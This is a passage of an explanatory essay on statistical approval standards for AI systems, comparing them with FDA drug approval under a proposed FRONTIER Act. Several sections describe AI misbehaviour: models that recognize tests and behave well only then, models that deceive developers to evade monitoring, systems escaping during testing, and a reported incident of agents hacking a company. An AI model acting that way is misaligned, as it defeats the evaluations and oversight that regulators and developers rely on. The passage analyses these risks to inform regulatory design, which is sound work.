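Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.999 only doubles the number of tests but cuts the chance that an approved system is unsafe by a factor of 50. However, more than half of safe systems will fail at least once on the way to 0.999, so a developer that gives up after one failure will abandon many of them. With the costs of the running example, the developer would give up, because 0.04 is far below its rejection standard of 0.249. A developer at the bottom of the earlier table would continue after two early failures and stop at the third. That count is approximate, because its losses come in jumps here and the model assumes a smooth flow of results.

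The number of tests is roughly the required change in log odds divided by the difference between the two failure rates. If both rates are a hundred times lower, so that the tester has to distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in 100,000, reaching 0.999 takes about 860,000 clean tests.

If a specialist has to check each run and a test costs $1,000, the 8,611 tests cost $8.6 million. That is under 1 percent of the $1 billion that a developer must have spent on AI in three years to count as large under the FRONTIER Act. Testing for failures a hundred times rarer would cost $860 million.

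These prices give the ratio in the earlier table. Moving the log odds by one unit takes around a thousand tests on average, which cost about a million dollars. If approval is worth a billion dollars, the ratio is about 1,000, and developers abandon almost no safe systems under the strict standard. For the rarer failures, the ratio is about 10, and developers abandon most safe systems.

Failure rates also have to be low enough for how people will use the system. If users give it a million tasks a day, a system that fails once in 10,000 tasks fails about a hundred times a day. That may be acceptable when a failure is a deleted file, but not when it is a catastrophe by the FRONTIER Act's definition. Counting failures is close to useless for harms on that scale, so testers have to look for warning signs, such as whether a model can explain how to make a weapon.

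Such heavy use also produces evidence quickly. At a million tasks a day, users run 8,611 tasks in about twelve minutes. For failures that people notice and can repair, the regulator would therefore learn far more from release followed by withdrawal than from any trial, as long as somebody counts the failures.

### Testing the premises on AI

**Tests also improve the product.** In Wald's problem a test changes only the belief about a product, but AI developers use the failures they find to change the system. Suppose a failure lowers the belief that a system is safe from 0.3 to 0.04, and the developer then makes a repair that has a 50% chance of making an unsafe system safe. The belief after the repair is 0.52, higher than before the failure. Being able to make repairs makes developers more persistent, so they abandon fewer safe systems under a strict standard. It also gives them a reason to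 search for failures.

The conclusion holds only if the repair works beyond the tests that exposed the problem. If the developer trains the system on those tests, it may learn to pass them and still fail elsewhere, so the regulator would learn nothing from a clean record on them. A standard would need new tests after every repair, preferably ones the developer has not seen.

An approved drug remains the compound that the company tested, but developers keep modifying AI models after approval. If each update has a 2 percent chance of making a safe system unsafe, a regulator's belief that the system is safe falls from 0.999 to 0.98 after one update and to 0.78 after twelve. If the regulator insisted on 0.999, it would have to ask for new evidence after every update.

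An approval that lasts only until the next update is also worth less. If its value falls to a tenth of what it was, $vm/c$ drops from 100 to 10, and the share of safe systems abandoned rises from 3 to 78 percent. Frequent updates make a strict standard more discouraging than the model predicts, unless most of the old evidence carries over. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem because its outside assessors judge a company's procedures instead of approving each version, and only a substantial modification requires a new public report.

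**A model may recognize a test.** If an unsafe system can tell when it is under test and behaves well only then, more tests of the same kind do not help. Suppose one unsafe system in ten can do this reliably. Even an unlimited number of clean tests raises a belief of 0.3 only to

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7\times 0.1} = 0.81.$$

A standard of 0.999 is attainable only if fewer than one unsafe system in about 2,300 can stage safe behaviour during tests. If more can, a developer cannot meet the standard at any budget, and one that foresees this will not start testing. A regulator could respond by accepting only evidence that the system cannot stage, such as results from tests that look exactly like ordinary use or an examination of what happens inside the model. This would direct safety research towards a problem that developers otherwise have little commercial reason to solve. The FRONTIER Act requires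 developers to report a related kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

**Developers can hide results.** An AI developer can run thousands of tests on its own computers without anybody outside knowing, whereas a drug trial needs hospitals, patients and an application to the FDA. Leaving out one failure saves the developer 2,557 clean tests, or $2.6 million at $1,000 each. As with repeated hidden drug trials, a regulator that suspects this has to ask for more evidence, which hurts honest developers.

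The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to all the records they reasonably need and prohibit knowingly false statements in release reports, but it would not create a register where developers list tests before running them. Without one, the models that assume test results are public overstate how much the regulator would learn under an approval standard.

Competition can make the developer give up sooner. Suppose approval is worth nothing once a rival has taken the market, and the developer expects this to happen, on average, in the time the log odds take to drift by one unit. That is somewhat shorter than an average testing program in the running example. With an approval standard of 0.9, the developer gives up when its belief that the system is good falls to 0.246, instead of 0.107. Even when no rival appears, it abandons 75 percent of good systems instead of 27 percent.

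The size of this effect depends on whether the rival must meet the same standard. If it must, neither can get ahead by skipping tests, and both have a reason to find faster ones. If the rival is in a country without a standard, testing puts the developer at a disadvantage, and it may move its release there. Many tests can run in parallel, so the race matters most for evidence that takes months to gather, such as how a system behaves during a long project.

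**Harm falls on outsiders.** Patients bear both the risks and the benefits of a drug. A dangerous AI model can harm people who never used it, and the harm may exceed everything its developer owns, so even full liability would not make the developer bear all of it. If the regulator counts harm to these people, its break-even belief rises, which is how it can reach a figure like 0.999. Harm to outsiders also favors a promised standard over one-shot application.

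**Testing can itself do harm.** In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the regulator wants the applicant to keep testing. An AI regulator may not, if a system can escape during a test or if its developer uses it internally before asking for approval. More testing may then make society worse off, and the regulator needs a power to halt it, like the FDA's clinical hold. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that several bills followed an incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. An approval standard that applied only at release would come too late for these dangers, but the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders cover development and internal use.

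### The comparison with drug approval

Daniel Carpenter, who studied FDA's mistaken approvals with Ting, and Carson Ezell examine the comparison directly in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a combination of minimum experiments and a government license that depends at least partly on the results. They argue that a simple copy of drug approval would fit advanced AI badly, for four reasons:

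- It is hard to define the product.
- The harms are so uncertain that nobody can assign them reliable probabilities.
- Risks may spread from one system or user to others.
- Many different parties build, adapt and deploy a single system.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule approval out. They expect regulators to learn from other forms of AI regulation, and they expect better evaluation methods to remove some of the obstacles.

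The objection that harms are uncertain is less damaging to a standard than it looks if experts disagree only about the size of the harm. Suppose one expert thinks a bad release does 99 times as much harm as a good one does good, and another thinks 9,999 times. Their break-even beliefs are 0.99 and 0.9999. In the example of rare failures, reaching those beliefs takes 6,044 and 11,169 clean tests, so a hundredfold disagreement about the harm less than doubles the evidence required. Disagreement about the starting belief matters less. A sceptic who starts at 0.03 instead of 0.3 needs about a third more tests to reach 0.999.

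Doubt about whether the tests measure the right thing is much more serious. If there is a one in ten chance that an unsafe system would pass because nobody thought to test for its danger, the regulator's belief that the system is safe cannot rise above 0.81, however many other tests it passes. This is the same limit as for a system that recognizes tests. Drug regulators can partly solve this problem with trials that measure whether patients live longer, which capture harms that nobody predicted. AI testers have no equally general measure.

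Formal work suggests combining approval or testing with other policies. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles find that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing is enough to achieve the best outcome for society. When tests are cheap, mandatory testing combined with liability comes close, even if developers cannot pay for all the harm they cause. This resembles Henry and colleagues' result on combining authorization with liability. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a technology whose dangers become clearer over time and find that society should adopt it gradually. A regulator could imitate this by first approving a system for a small group of users, then requiring more evidence for each extension.

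The main argument for an approval standard is that it makes the developer, which has the system and most of the information, pay for the evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce has to assemble a case against a model, perhaps within days, and defend it at a hearing, whereas an approval standard keeps a model off the market if evidence is lacking. The cost to developers of safe systems would be small wherever tests are cheap compared with expected revenue. The argument is strongest for irreversible harms.

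Opponents can point out that today's tests may not support a belief of 0.99, let alone 0.999. An agency with an unattainable standard would either approve nothing or approve on weaker grounds than it claimed, and developers would learn to satisfy the agency's tests instead of making safer systems. AEI's report argues for starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Requiring approval would also burden developers with modest revenue the most, and could leave the market to the few companies that can afford to produce the evidence.

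The effect of a threshold also depends on whether the regulator can commit to it. A new AI agency would have no reputation to protect, and its officials would face intense pressure after any incident. If developers expect the agency to raise the standard whenever a system comes close to meeting it, they will give up as early as they do in the game without commitment. A written rule, such as a fixed number of clean runs on tests that an outside body selects, would be easier to enforce. But developers would optimize for exactly that rule, so the agency would have to keep changing the tests without appearing to change the standard.
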